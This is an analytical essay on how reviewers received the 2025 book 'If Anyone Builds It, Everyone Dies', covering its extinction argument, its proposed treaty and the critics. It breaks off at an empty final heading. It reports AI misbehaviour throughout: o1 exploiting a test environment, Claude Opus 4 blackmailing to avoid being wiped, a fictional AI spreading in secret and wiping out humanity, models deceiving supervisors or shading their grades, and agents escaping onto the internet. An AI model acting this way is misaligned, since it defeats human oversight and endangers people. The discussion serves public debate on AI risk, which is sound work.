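# How the press and sceptics received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the 2025 case for banning superintelligence

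## What the book argues and what it asks governments to do

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every human, and humanity as a whole, at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, and they ask governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. Many large American and British newspapers reviewed the book that autumn, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it.

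Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They have worked there on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. By 2022 Yudkowsky had publicly despaired of solving it. On 1 April that year he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. With the book, he and Soares turned to the public and to governments. The Decoder reported in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

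Little, Brown published the American edition on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition, from Bodley Head, is subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book appeared on the New York Times bestseller lists of 5 October for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares spend the first part of the book on the case for extinction. It rests on five premises.

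1. Developers grow modern AI systems and do not design them. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the bad line and rewrite it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mass of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers ("weights") that an automated training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, and researchers can make out only fragments of what they do. The authors' example is a chatbot that threatened a New York Times reporter. Its developers had no faulty line to correct, because the behaviour came out of the weights.

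2. Training for competence produces systems that pursue goals. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the machine to have feelings here. In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that an AI "wants" something in their sense if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Systems that behave this way do better on many tasks, so training favours them. The book's example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one hacking exercise the server that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found an opening in the surrounding system, started the server itself and made it hand over the secret file.

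3. The goals will not be the ones that the developers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and it keeps whatever inner drives happen to produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes and so gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection had rewarded would hardly have predicted that. The authors think it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's goals would match human values by luck, and they expect the mismatch to look like indifference more than malice.

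4. A superintelligence would defeat human resistance. Here the example is Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. A spectator cannot say which moves it will play against a grandmaster, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but the spectator can say who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, and humans live on and use both.

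5. There is no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, and after this one there would be no engineers. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the book's comparison with space probes. A team can only approximate the conditions on Mars in its tests before the craft meets the real atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI case harder, because rocket scientists at least have precise engineering for the journey.

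The argument depends heavily on premise 5. If a system has the wrong goals but its makers can still switch it off and retrain it, premise 3 describes a defect of the kind software companies routinely deal with. The defect becomes fatal only once the system is strong enough for premise 4 to hold, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody can safely check such a system's goals in advance. A critic can therefore accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that training gets the goals close enough or that problems would appear while people could still correct them.

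MIRI researchers have since tried to support premise 3 with the behaviour of existing models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that users can still get frontier models to produce what their developers try to prevent, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. They consider these problems far easier than aligning a superintelligence. This is evidence that current methods are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the unreliability would be lethal. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, but they don't defend that view in full. They give general reasons meant to show only that success is "far from guaranteed", which they think is enough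 to justify a halt.

In the second part of the book, a fictional company named Galvanic finishes training Sable, a model that reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of words, and sets it to work on a large suite of mathematics problems, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video retelling. In the summary by Books That Slay, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Sable cannot yet redesign itself without putting its goals at risk, so it spreads in secret, gathers money and influence through scams, remote work and bribery, and sabotages rival AI projects. It then designs a virus that at first seems mild but later causes many kinds of cancer. The weakened survivors rely increasingly on AI until Sable becomes superintelligent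 and humanity dies out.

The story illustrates the premises and is not a forecast, since the authors could not know the actual route if premise 4 is right. They also do not think a later start alone would save the characters. In the supplement, under *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they allow that governments could require DNA laboratories to screen their orders or could secure the internet against intruders, but they hold that extra time matters only if humanity uses it to change course.

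### A conditional claim with no date

As Scher and colleagues quote the book, its thesis covers only a superintelligence that someone builds with "anything remotely like current techniques" and on the present understanding of AI. It does not cover the chatbots now in use, or a superintelligence based on a quite different and much better understood science.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict what year superintelligence will be built. A slow decade for AI would therefore not refute their argument, and AI researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near can accept that building it would kill everyone without feeling great alarm. To justify an immediate halt, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, so nobody can plan to stop just short of it.

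Vox reported that Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.5 percent, and Soares puts it above 95 percent. But the case for a halt does not depend on estimates this high. Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's technical governance team, argue for one on the assumption of a 10 percent chance of extinction. They observe that the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, with far fewer lives at stake. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

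### The terms of the ban

Yudkowsky and Soares sketch the proposal in the book. The online supplement contains a fuller version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration, warning that they are not policymakers and that the figures are guesses. The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues sets out a closely related agreement. All three would control the specialised chips, large training runs and better algorithms that AI progress currently depends on.

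Chips come first because they are the easiest to find. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the supplement, explains that only a few firms make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips and draw as much power as a small city, so satellites can spot them.

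The book suggests limiting unmonitored chips to eight of the most advanced graphics processors of 2024, the type of chip on which most AI runs. In the supplement, under *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, the authors concede that "something would be lost" if the law barred a private individual from owning a ninth. But nine of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost at least $270,000, and the authors would rather hamper a few hobbyists than set the limit too high. The draft treaty doubles the limit to the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep larger clusters only in facilities that their government has declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency, whose inspectors would continuously check what the chips are doing. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters. Chip factories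 could keep producing AI chips only where the agency can track the output.

The draft treaty also caps the size of training runs, measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. States would forbid any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, hand over the training code and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, to prevent developers from improving an old model in stages of any size they like.

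These ceilings would restrict AI development immediately. Scher and colleagues, who use the same 10^24 limit, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a lab could not legally train it again. The proposal would keep new general-purpose models somewhat below the level that developers had already reached, but existing models could still be used.

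Without a ban on research, the other two controls would weaken, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A capability that needs a forbidden run of just over 10^24 operations today would then need about 4 × 10^21, below even the reporting threshold. States would therefore also have to stop work on more capable or more efficient general models, on training methods that spread the job across many ordinary computers, on better AI chips, and on approaches to AI other than machine learning. Inspectors could interview former researchers in these areas and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. In a note to the draft treaty, the authors suggest that states consider extending the concept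 of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares say most people would notice little change under the ban. In the supplement's section *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that ChatGPT could stay and work on self-driving cars could continue. They also favour exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". The draft treaty allows for such narrow systems by letting the agency's executive council authorise particular activities by a two-thirds majority, including some training runs above the general limit. In the same section of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the United States over-regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power, but they describe superintelligence as the rare technology for which a ban is right.

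Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to be worldwide because a partial one would only change who builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They propose that the United States and China lead the coalition together. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea of a single international laboratory that would build superintelligence carefully on everyone's behalf. They write in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist can.

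The best-known part of the plan is its use of force as the final means of enforcement. Article XII of the draft treaty permits "Protective Actions" where credible evidence shows that a state or other actor is breaching the treaty by working toward superintelligence, or is about to do so. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They can also be used against states that never signed the treaty or have withdrawn from it. The drafters call them a last resort, to be used only after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. An attacking state must limit harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what it is targeting and why, stop when the threat has ended, and take no territory. Other parties to the treaty agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. States outside the treaty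 have made no such agreement, so striking one risks war.

In the main text of their November paper, Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then say only that countries could escalate to "other means at their disposal". Military action fits that phrase, but they name it explicitly only in the supplement, a difference that matters for judging what MIRI proposes.

The drafters define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. They therefore presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build one, so nobody has to prove that a project aims at superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would enforce the limits on chips and computation, and the definition would mainly explain why those limits exist.

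The treaty has no expiry date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades and suggest conditions for ending it, including a field of alignment research with years of successful results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that monitoring cannot last forever, because knowledge leaks and hardware improves, and say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will need some other way out. They discuss one, making humans more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment.

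## Reviewers who found the warning credible

In ten favourable reviews from the British, American, New Zealand, Indian and Spanish press, hardly any reviewers say that Yudkowsky and Soares are right. They praise the book as clear or plausible, and occasionally come close to calling it correct. Those who call it clear mean that a newcomer can follow the argument, while those who call it plausible think the danger might be real, which can be reason enough to act without accepting the thesis outright.

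Eight of the ten reviewers found the danger at least plausible, though this count is rough because reviewers seldom say how likely they think extinction is. Booklist gave the book a starred review and called it a "fire alarm", but asked people to take it seriously whatever they thought of its conclusions. *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, a March 2026 review in El Español's culture magazine, El Cultural, praised the book's explanations but doubted its prediction of an apocalypse.

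### How far the main reviewers went

Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, came closest to full agreement. In *AI — it's going to kill us all* (13 September 2025), he called the book compelling, disturbing and at times like a thriller. He found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong, because the outcome was so terrible. He could see no way to avoid that outcome, whereas the authors think there is one.

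David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, wrote on 22 September that the book "is as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". He gave two reasons for not dismissing it. Yudkowsky could be right even if he is a serial doom-monger, and readers have a motive to disbelieve him, since hardly anyone wants to learn that their children may not grow up. The feeling that the conclusion is absurd is therefore poor evidence against it. Shariatmadari thought that superintelligent AI is dangerous, that people can still take steps to avert disaster, and that anyone who cares about the future should read the arguments. His review endorses the warning and some kind of action, but does not go as far as endorsing the treaty.

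Both of his reasons are sound, but they are only reasons not to dismiss the book. They aren't evidence that training gives an AI the wrong goals, or that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky's record, which includes failed predictions, is also relevant when a reader can't assess the argument and has to decide how far to trust him.

Paul Wood sided with the authors more openly in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, written for The Spectator's American edition. (The magazine's British reviewer was hostile. The Spectator Australia carried that review as *The end is nigh* (2025), with a subheading that includes the phrase "third-rate sci-fi".) Wood accepts that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", that nobody knows exactly how to make them do what people want, and that an AI will at the very least try to survive. He doesn't say that extinction is likely,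 but he would err on the side of caution given "even the slimmest chance" of it.

That rule requires very little evidence, but it gives no way to weigh the risk against the harm a halt would do. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, raised this problem when Wood consulted him. Aaronson puts the chance that AI kills everyone at "2 percent or higher", but he would weigh even that against nuclear war, climate change and the hundreds of millions of people dying of diseases that AI might help to cure. Two percent of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, roughly the scale of the benefit he has in mind. The comparison may still favour caution, because a halt might only delay the cures, while extinction would also end every future generation. But the trade-off matters at 2 percent in a way it hardly does at Soares's 95 percent, so a reviewer who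 says only that the warning is "plausible" has not settled whether a halt is justified.

Danyl McLauchlan of the New Zealand Listener gives more space to the counterarguments. In *Book of the Day*, McLauchlan (2025) lists several that a reader might find comforting: progress might plateau, rising costs might constrain it, safety researchers keep inventing new methods, and today's models are statistical tools with no agency of their own. His favourite objection comes from astronomy. If technological civilisations tend to build machines that harness the energy of whole stars, the night sky should be dark, and it isn't. That is some evidence against a superintelligence that spreads across the galaxy, but the sky would look the same if no other civilisation had got far enough to build one. McLauchlan doesn't settle any of these objections. He says Yudkowsky would scorn them all as motivated reasoning,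 and ends by asking how many chances readers want to take with the species.

The shorter American reviews are more guarded than their wording suggests. Kevin Canfield, in the San Francisco Chronicle, found the arguments powerful and recommended the book. The Kirkus reviewer was persuaded that "the risks are elevated and time is short" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kirkus Reviews, 2025), but someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could say the same. Publishers Weekly's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls the book "a frightening warning that deserves to be reckoned with", but criticises its uneven parables and "precious few opposing viewpoints". The complaint about opposing views is more serious, because readers who see only one side will struggle to judge whether the case is correct.

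Prosenjit Datta, a former editor of two Indian business magazines, goes further than they do. In his Business Standard review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Destructive potential of sentient AI* (2026), he accepts that engineers don't fully understand how their models reach their answers. He expects AI models to produce more intelligent successors until superintelligence arrives, possibly within years, and agrees that it could end humanity out of indifference. He thinks the first part of the book brings great clarity to the subject, but he finds the book hard going and its style tedious in places. Transformer's *Book Review* similarly calls the book a needed wake-up call but "a chore to read".

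The El Español review opens with two camps of prophets, one promising great benefits from unregulated AI and the other an almost inevitable apocalypse, and says that neither outcome seems likely. It praises the book's accessible examples and treats it as more a warning than a prediction. It presents a sentence from a 2023 open statement as the book's conclusion, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Datta points out that Yudkowsky and Soares, who signed that statement, considered it a severe understatement. The reviewer was therefore recommending a milder argument than the one the book makes.

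### Clear to readers who did not believe it

People who reject the book's thesis often praise its explanations as warmly as those who accept it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first two parts the best available account of the basic risk for a general audience, one the writer would happily recommend to lay readers. But the writer is "not persuaded of the book's thesis", because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered, and suggests skipping the last part, on what should be done.

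Williams (2026), in *Book review*, credits Yudkowsky and Soares with explaining aspects of machine learning he hadn't entirely grasped. He follows their argument to a machine whose wants nobody knows, but not to the claim that it would want the whole Earth for itself. He writes that maximum consumption may be the default of American capitalism, but it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would share that drive. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require that drive, only goals that more resources would serve. Williams could still fairly ask how they know that the machine's goals would have no natural stopping point.

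In Japan, the columnist yomoyomo (2026) admits in *触媒としての人工知能* to having expected to dislike the book. Yomoyomo prefers the moderate view that AI is a normal technology and distrusts both the prophets of doom and those who want AI to go faster. Even so, the column finds the book's argument plausible in about the weakest sense, as a possibility that nobody should reject out of hand. It also notes how hard the authors worked to reach ordinary readers, with stories about Chernobyl and the Wright brothers.

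### The warning without the ban

Of the main reviewers, only Wood clearly wants the race to superintelligence stopped. His title calls for pulling the plug, and he ends by hoping that enough people will wake up and end what the authors call a "suicide race". He reports, without endorsing it, Soares's view that the last-resort strikes on data centres should extend even to a nuclear-armed rogue state.

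The others mostly doubt that a ban will happen. McLauchlan notes that the largest American technology companies have bet heavily on AI and that Nvidia, which makes the chips Yudkowsky wants to restrict, is the world's most valuable company. He thinks nobody will write off that much shareholder value. Datta calls the last part of the book "wishful thinking", because the United States has already put innovation ahead of safeguards. The Kirkus reviewer counts the hope that world leaders will agree among the things that seem "extreme or unrealistic". Aaronson told Wood that he agrees with much of what Yudkowsky's side wants, including international bodies with the power to pause AI or shut it down, but that these measures are far outside what is politically possible now.

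These forecasts about governments don't show that a ban would be a mistake. If the five premises hold, a ban may still be the best remedy available, even if it is unlikely to happen. Reviewers who accept the danger but dismiss the treaty ought to say what should happen instead, and few do.

### What the reviewers checked

Most of the favourable reviewers took the premises from the book and judged them by how convincing they sounded. Datta says the authors have "serious credentials" and relies on the 2023 statement, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers behind the current generation of AI. This is a reasonable way to decide the subject deserves attention. But the signatories said only that the risk of extinction should be a priority. They didn't say extinction was nearly certain or ask for a ban.

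The endorsements on the book's website, under *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are similarly mixed. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, says the book makes a compelling case that human-level AI would almost certainly lead to annihilation. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, writes that readers needn't agree with the prediction or the prescriptions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". Aaronson, also quoted on the page, wants everyone who cares about the future to read the book and "debate its ideas", though his 2 percent puts him far from agreeing with it.

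Reviewers repeated some of the book's claims with little scrutiny. Wood and McLauchlan both cite its comparison between transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, and brain cells, which manage a few hundred at best. Wood then describes a machine that does a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which is about 12,000 times human speed. McLauchlan equates a week for humans with a century for the machine, which is about 5,200 times. The switching speeds differ by a factor of around ten million, but neither estimate follows from them, because a brain uses billions of cells at once and a chip may need many operations for a single step of thought. A superintelligence might well think much faster than people, but this comparison doesn't establish how much faster.

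Wood looked for evidence of his own. He describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned that its servers would be wiped at 5 p.m. The testers had given it a fake email system with planted evidence of an executive's affair, and the model threatened to expose the man unless he cancelled the wipe. The result supports the premise that trained systems can pursue goals against their operators' wishes. It doesn't show that every AI will fight for its survival, since the testers had arranged both the threat and the means of blackmail. Wood also mentions a chatbot that convinced an elderly man from New Jersey to set out to meet it in New York; the man fell on the way and later died. Existing systems can evidently manipulate some people, but defeating all of humanity would require far greater abilities.

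He also asked Rod Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, about the book's story, and Brooks called it "crap". Brooks says that nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the book's claim is about what would happen if someone did. His other objections address that claim more directly. He denies that AI has goals of its own, and he argues that robots spread so slowly that people would have time to stop a malevolent one. He says that anyone chased by a killer robot can just shut the door. But the AI in the book acts through money, hired help and biology, so shutting a door would do little to stop it. Brooks also thinks that people enjoy imagining powerful things that will kill them, which would be a motive to believe the warning, in contrast to Shariatmadari's motive to disbelieve it.

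A better test came after the book was finished. In *If we don’t control the AI industry*, a joint review of two AI books for Pearls and Irritations, Michael Noetel recalls the day Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Musk spent hours trying to fix it himself and then admitted defeat. The episode fits the first premise well, but it is little help in judging whether an AI's goals would be lethal. *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a 2026 article in the Swiss outlet Watson, points to models that pass bar exams and win medals at mathematics olympiads, and finds little empirical evidence against the book's claim that AI will keep getting more powerful. This bears on whether someone could build a superintelligence, but hardly on what it would do.

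The 2025 reviewers were writing before the events of the following summer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and, in July 2026, hacked other companies. This is stronger evidence than the blackmail test, because the companies were real and nobody had meant the agents to attack them. But people could still shut these agents down, so the premise that there is no second attempt remains untested.

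The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the most careful of the sympathetic reviews, examines the book's case premise by premise. Its reviewer readily accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity, and compares human plans to contain one with a crowd of five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. The reviewer was unsure before reading the book whether developers could give an AI safe goals, and remained unsure afterwards. Present training often fails, but it also makes a model answer "four" to "what's 2+2?" every time, and the book doesn't show convincingly that safe goals are out of reach.

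The same reviewer finds two further assumptions that the authors barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The authors need both to argue from "this would be deadly" to "ban it now". If a much better ChatGPT could cure cancer without long-term goals of its own, stopping all progress would give up a great deal for little safety. If a laboratory could build superintelligence by accident overnight, waiting would be fatal, but the reviewer thinks this is the weakest part of the case. The reviewer still concludes that no company should be trying to build superintelligence, but doubts that the world will agree to a ban without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and beyond control.

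## Reviewers who found the case for extinction unproven

Other reviewers followed the same argument but were not convinced, including Jacob Aron of New Scientist, Ian Leslie in The Observer, James Ball in the British Spectator, Steven Levy of Wired and Sigal Samuel of Vox. Some still liked the book. Leslie thought it "a lot of fun" for a work about human extinction and Aron called it "extremely readable", but Ball did not enjoy it.

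Ball thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't given enough reason to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book "did not convince" him, but he allows that this might be the doomsday prediction that comes true. Aron's review ran under the headline *No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says*, which makes the stronger claim that the thesis is false. That claim needs its own argument, because the book's conclusion could be true even if its case is flawed. Nobody needs to take precautions against a false thesis, but if it's merely unproven, the need for them depends heavily on how likely it is to be true.

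Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, draws a similar distinction in replying to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who had reviewed the book. Harms says the book's thesis is that everyone will die, which differs from the claim that "readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it". He thinks a non-expert who finishes this one short book as pessimistic as its authors has made an error. Their pessimism, he says, came from years of looking for solutions and finding none. Readers can't inspect those years of failed work, so by Harms's own standard a reviewer who came away interested but unsure read the book correctly.

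### The missing steps

Ball accepts the first premise and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares explain well how current models work and why nobody fully understands them. But he objects that they then jump to a far more advanced AI that could easily kill everyone, without explaining how anyone would develop it, why safeguards would "inevitably fail" or why humans would "necessarily be killed".

The missing route weakens the book's case for acting quickly but barely affects its main thesis, which is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. Leslie was also not convinced that superintelligence is imminent, or that it would probably wipe out humanity if it came. Soares doesn't claim to know when it will come either. He told Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, that it "could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years".

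The journalist Matthew Yglesias shares Leslie's first doubt but not the second. He doubts that superintelligence is near but agrees that unleashing one with our present understanding would be profoundly dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, included his response in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a collection of early responses.

Ball's point about safeguards is more threatening, since it bears on premises 3 and 5 (that an AI's goals will come out wrong, and that nobody gets a second attempt). Yudkowsky and Soares discuss several proposed safeguards in the online supplement, under *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Elon Musk hopes to build an AI that seeks the truth. They answer that training a model for truth-seeking doesn't make it care about truth, and that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything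 would still be lethal, because keeping humans happy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. The AI researcher Yann LeCun would make AI systems submissive, with guardrails. Yudkowsky and Soares find his plan too vague to criticise in detail, but they point out that as late as 2023 he said companies would never connect hard-to-control systems to the internet and let them do whatever they want, and that people have since done so.

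Some companies also hope that AI systems will do the alignment research. OpenAI built its superalignment programme around this idea before the programme collapsed, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic's strategy now relies on a version of it. They object that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a mistaken one, or from a trap. Human scientists have made little progress in seventy years in understanding how to craft intelligence, so an AI that could do it would probably be clever enough to deceive its supervisors. If the supervisors keep catching flawed plans and asking for new ones, they may just end up with a plan too complicated for them to find the flaw.

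These are good reasons to distrust the particular plans, but they don't establish Ball's "inevitably", because someone may still produce a convincing plan. The replies also rely on premise 3 itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say repeatedly that how developers train an AI while it is "young" has little bearing on what it will pursue once it matures. Doubters want this claim demonstrated, and if early training has lasting effects, some of the plans look better.

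Yudkowsky and Soares add that large companies are often less competent than outsiders assume, though mostly in areas that aren't core to their profits. The man who wrote the official American advice to use short gibberish passwords apologised for it in 2017, yet banks were still demanding such passwords in 2025. An AI that ignores its customers would hurt profits, so its developer has good reason to fix ordinary disobedience. The comparison with banks is more worrying for a fault that stays hidden until the system is powerful, because it wouldn't hurt profits until then.

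### Parables in place of evidence

Most chapters open with a parable, and Ball thought these had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". In one, the gods of various species compete for dominion. The ape god thinks he has already won because his apes have learned to think, and the other gods can't understand his confidence. Another uses alien birds that keep stones in their nests to explain, over six pages, that an intelligent AI might not share human values. Elsewhere the Aztecs confidently await the Spaniards, unaware that guns exist. Ball noticed that the sceptic in these stories tends to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character and then die horribly.

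Many other reviewers make the same complaint. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in Reason, says the book supports an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by critics at the AI start-up Mechanize, describes the case as vague theory illustrated with lengthy parables. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, objects to "so many parables". Mowshowitz defends some of this as necessary because people misread arguments about AI in ways a writer wouldn't anticipate.

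Bentham's Bulldog put the complaint more precisely. He says Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI would acquire strange goals mostly by pointing out that evolution gave humans strange goals, and that they don't deal with the ways evolution differs from AI training. Harms replies that they do give simple arguments, and then spend many words on stories because newcomers find stories most useful. He admits that the main text doesn't fully explore the differences. In the supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 4*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the question of how training differs from natural selection among those the chapter covers "implicitly", which is roughly what Bentham's Bulldog objected to.

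On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the book's comparison with sweet food by saying that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could invent Oreos. He expects something similar to happen with AI systems that seem helpful today.

Human evolution is a real case, so it counts as evidence. It refutes the claim that rewarding a behaviour must produce a matching goal. But a single case can't show how often the mismatch happens or how bad it usually is, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show much more than that it can happen before concluding that an AI's goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Their parable of the alien birds doesn't help, because they decided what the birds would want. The economist Robin Hanson takes them to hold that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and he doubts it. Mowshowitz says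 they never claimed anything so strong. If training does allow some prediction, we need to know how much, and the parable doesn't show that.

Reason's demand for evidence goes too far when applied to the whole thesis, because nobody would be left to review the data if a superintelligence killed everyone. The demand is fair for premises 2 and 3, which researchers can partly test on existing models.

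### What the machine would have to want

Aron went further, calling the argument compelling but "fatally flawed" and concluding that people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. According to Mowshowitz, the only flaw Aron explains concerns what it means for an AI to "want" something. If so, Aron is disputing premise 2, the claim that training for competence produces systems that pursue goals. Mowshowitz thinks the book answers this objection in detail and plainly dislikes the review, so his summary may understate Aron's case.

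If Aron means that machines have no feelings or desires, his objection does not apply, because the book's sense of "want" requires neither. A chess program can beat a player without longing to win. A better objection is that an AI might be superb at the tasks it receives and pursue nothing beyond them. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, centred his review on this kind of doubt, arguing that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things.

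Miller has since reported some evidence against his own position. In an Anthropic experiment, AI models graded transcripts after learning that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author "punished". They gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a positive judgment would bring the punishment, the figure dropped to 3 percent, although the models had no memory of the first round. So the models seem to have been steering toward sparing the author instead of grading honestly. Miller says only that this sort of wanting "might be starting to happen". He is right to be cautious, since a reluctance to get someone punished is far from a long-term goal. The reluctance is also recognisably human, so the result supports premise 2 more than premise 3.

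Even a clear gap in premise 2 would only mean that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals. Since it still might, the gap wouldn't be fatal in the sense of Aron's headline. To justify moving everyone's effort to climate change, Aron would have to show that the danger from superintelligence is very small or that work on it is hopeless.

### Too strange to believe

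Levy said his gut feeling was that the book's scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but he couldn't be sure that the authors were wrong. He thought their remedies were even less likely than the extinction they were meant to prevent. Still, the catastrophe didn't seem impossible to him, and he mentioned a study in which an AI contemplated blackmail.

This objection applies mainly to the stories, and through them to premise 4, that a superintelligence would defeat human resistance. Any detailed story is less probable than the general claim it illustrates, because each added detail could turn out differently. A reader can find the tale of Sable absurd and still think that a superintelligence would win somehow. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about a suggestion from Danielle Fong, whose reaction he collected, that a president might hand power to an AI version of himself. He agrees that this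 could happen but says the book's case doesn't need such details.

The Aztec parable can be read as a reply to Levy, since an accurate description of a gun would have sounded bizarre to people who had never seen one. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect real events to be sillier than their worst-case scenarios. In their example, a young AI regularly tells its operators that it will betray them when it matures. The company blames "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and trains the AI to stop saying so.

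A gut feeling that something is strange mostly reflects how far it is from ordinary experience. A superintelligence would be strange whether it was deadly or harmless, so the feeling is weak evidence of which it would be. The feeling still has some value, because people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong every time. On that evidence, Levy's conclusion that extinction is improbable but that he can't exclude it seems reasonable. However, he doesn't say how improbable he thinks it is, and a policy would depend on that.

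### The rabbit and the duck

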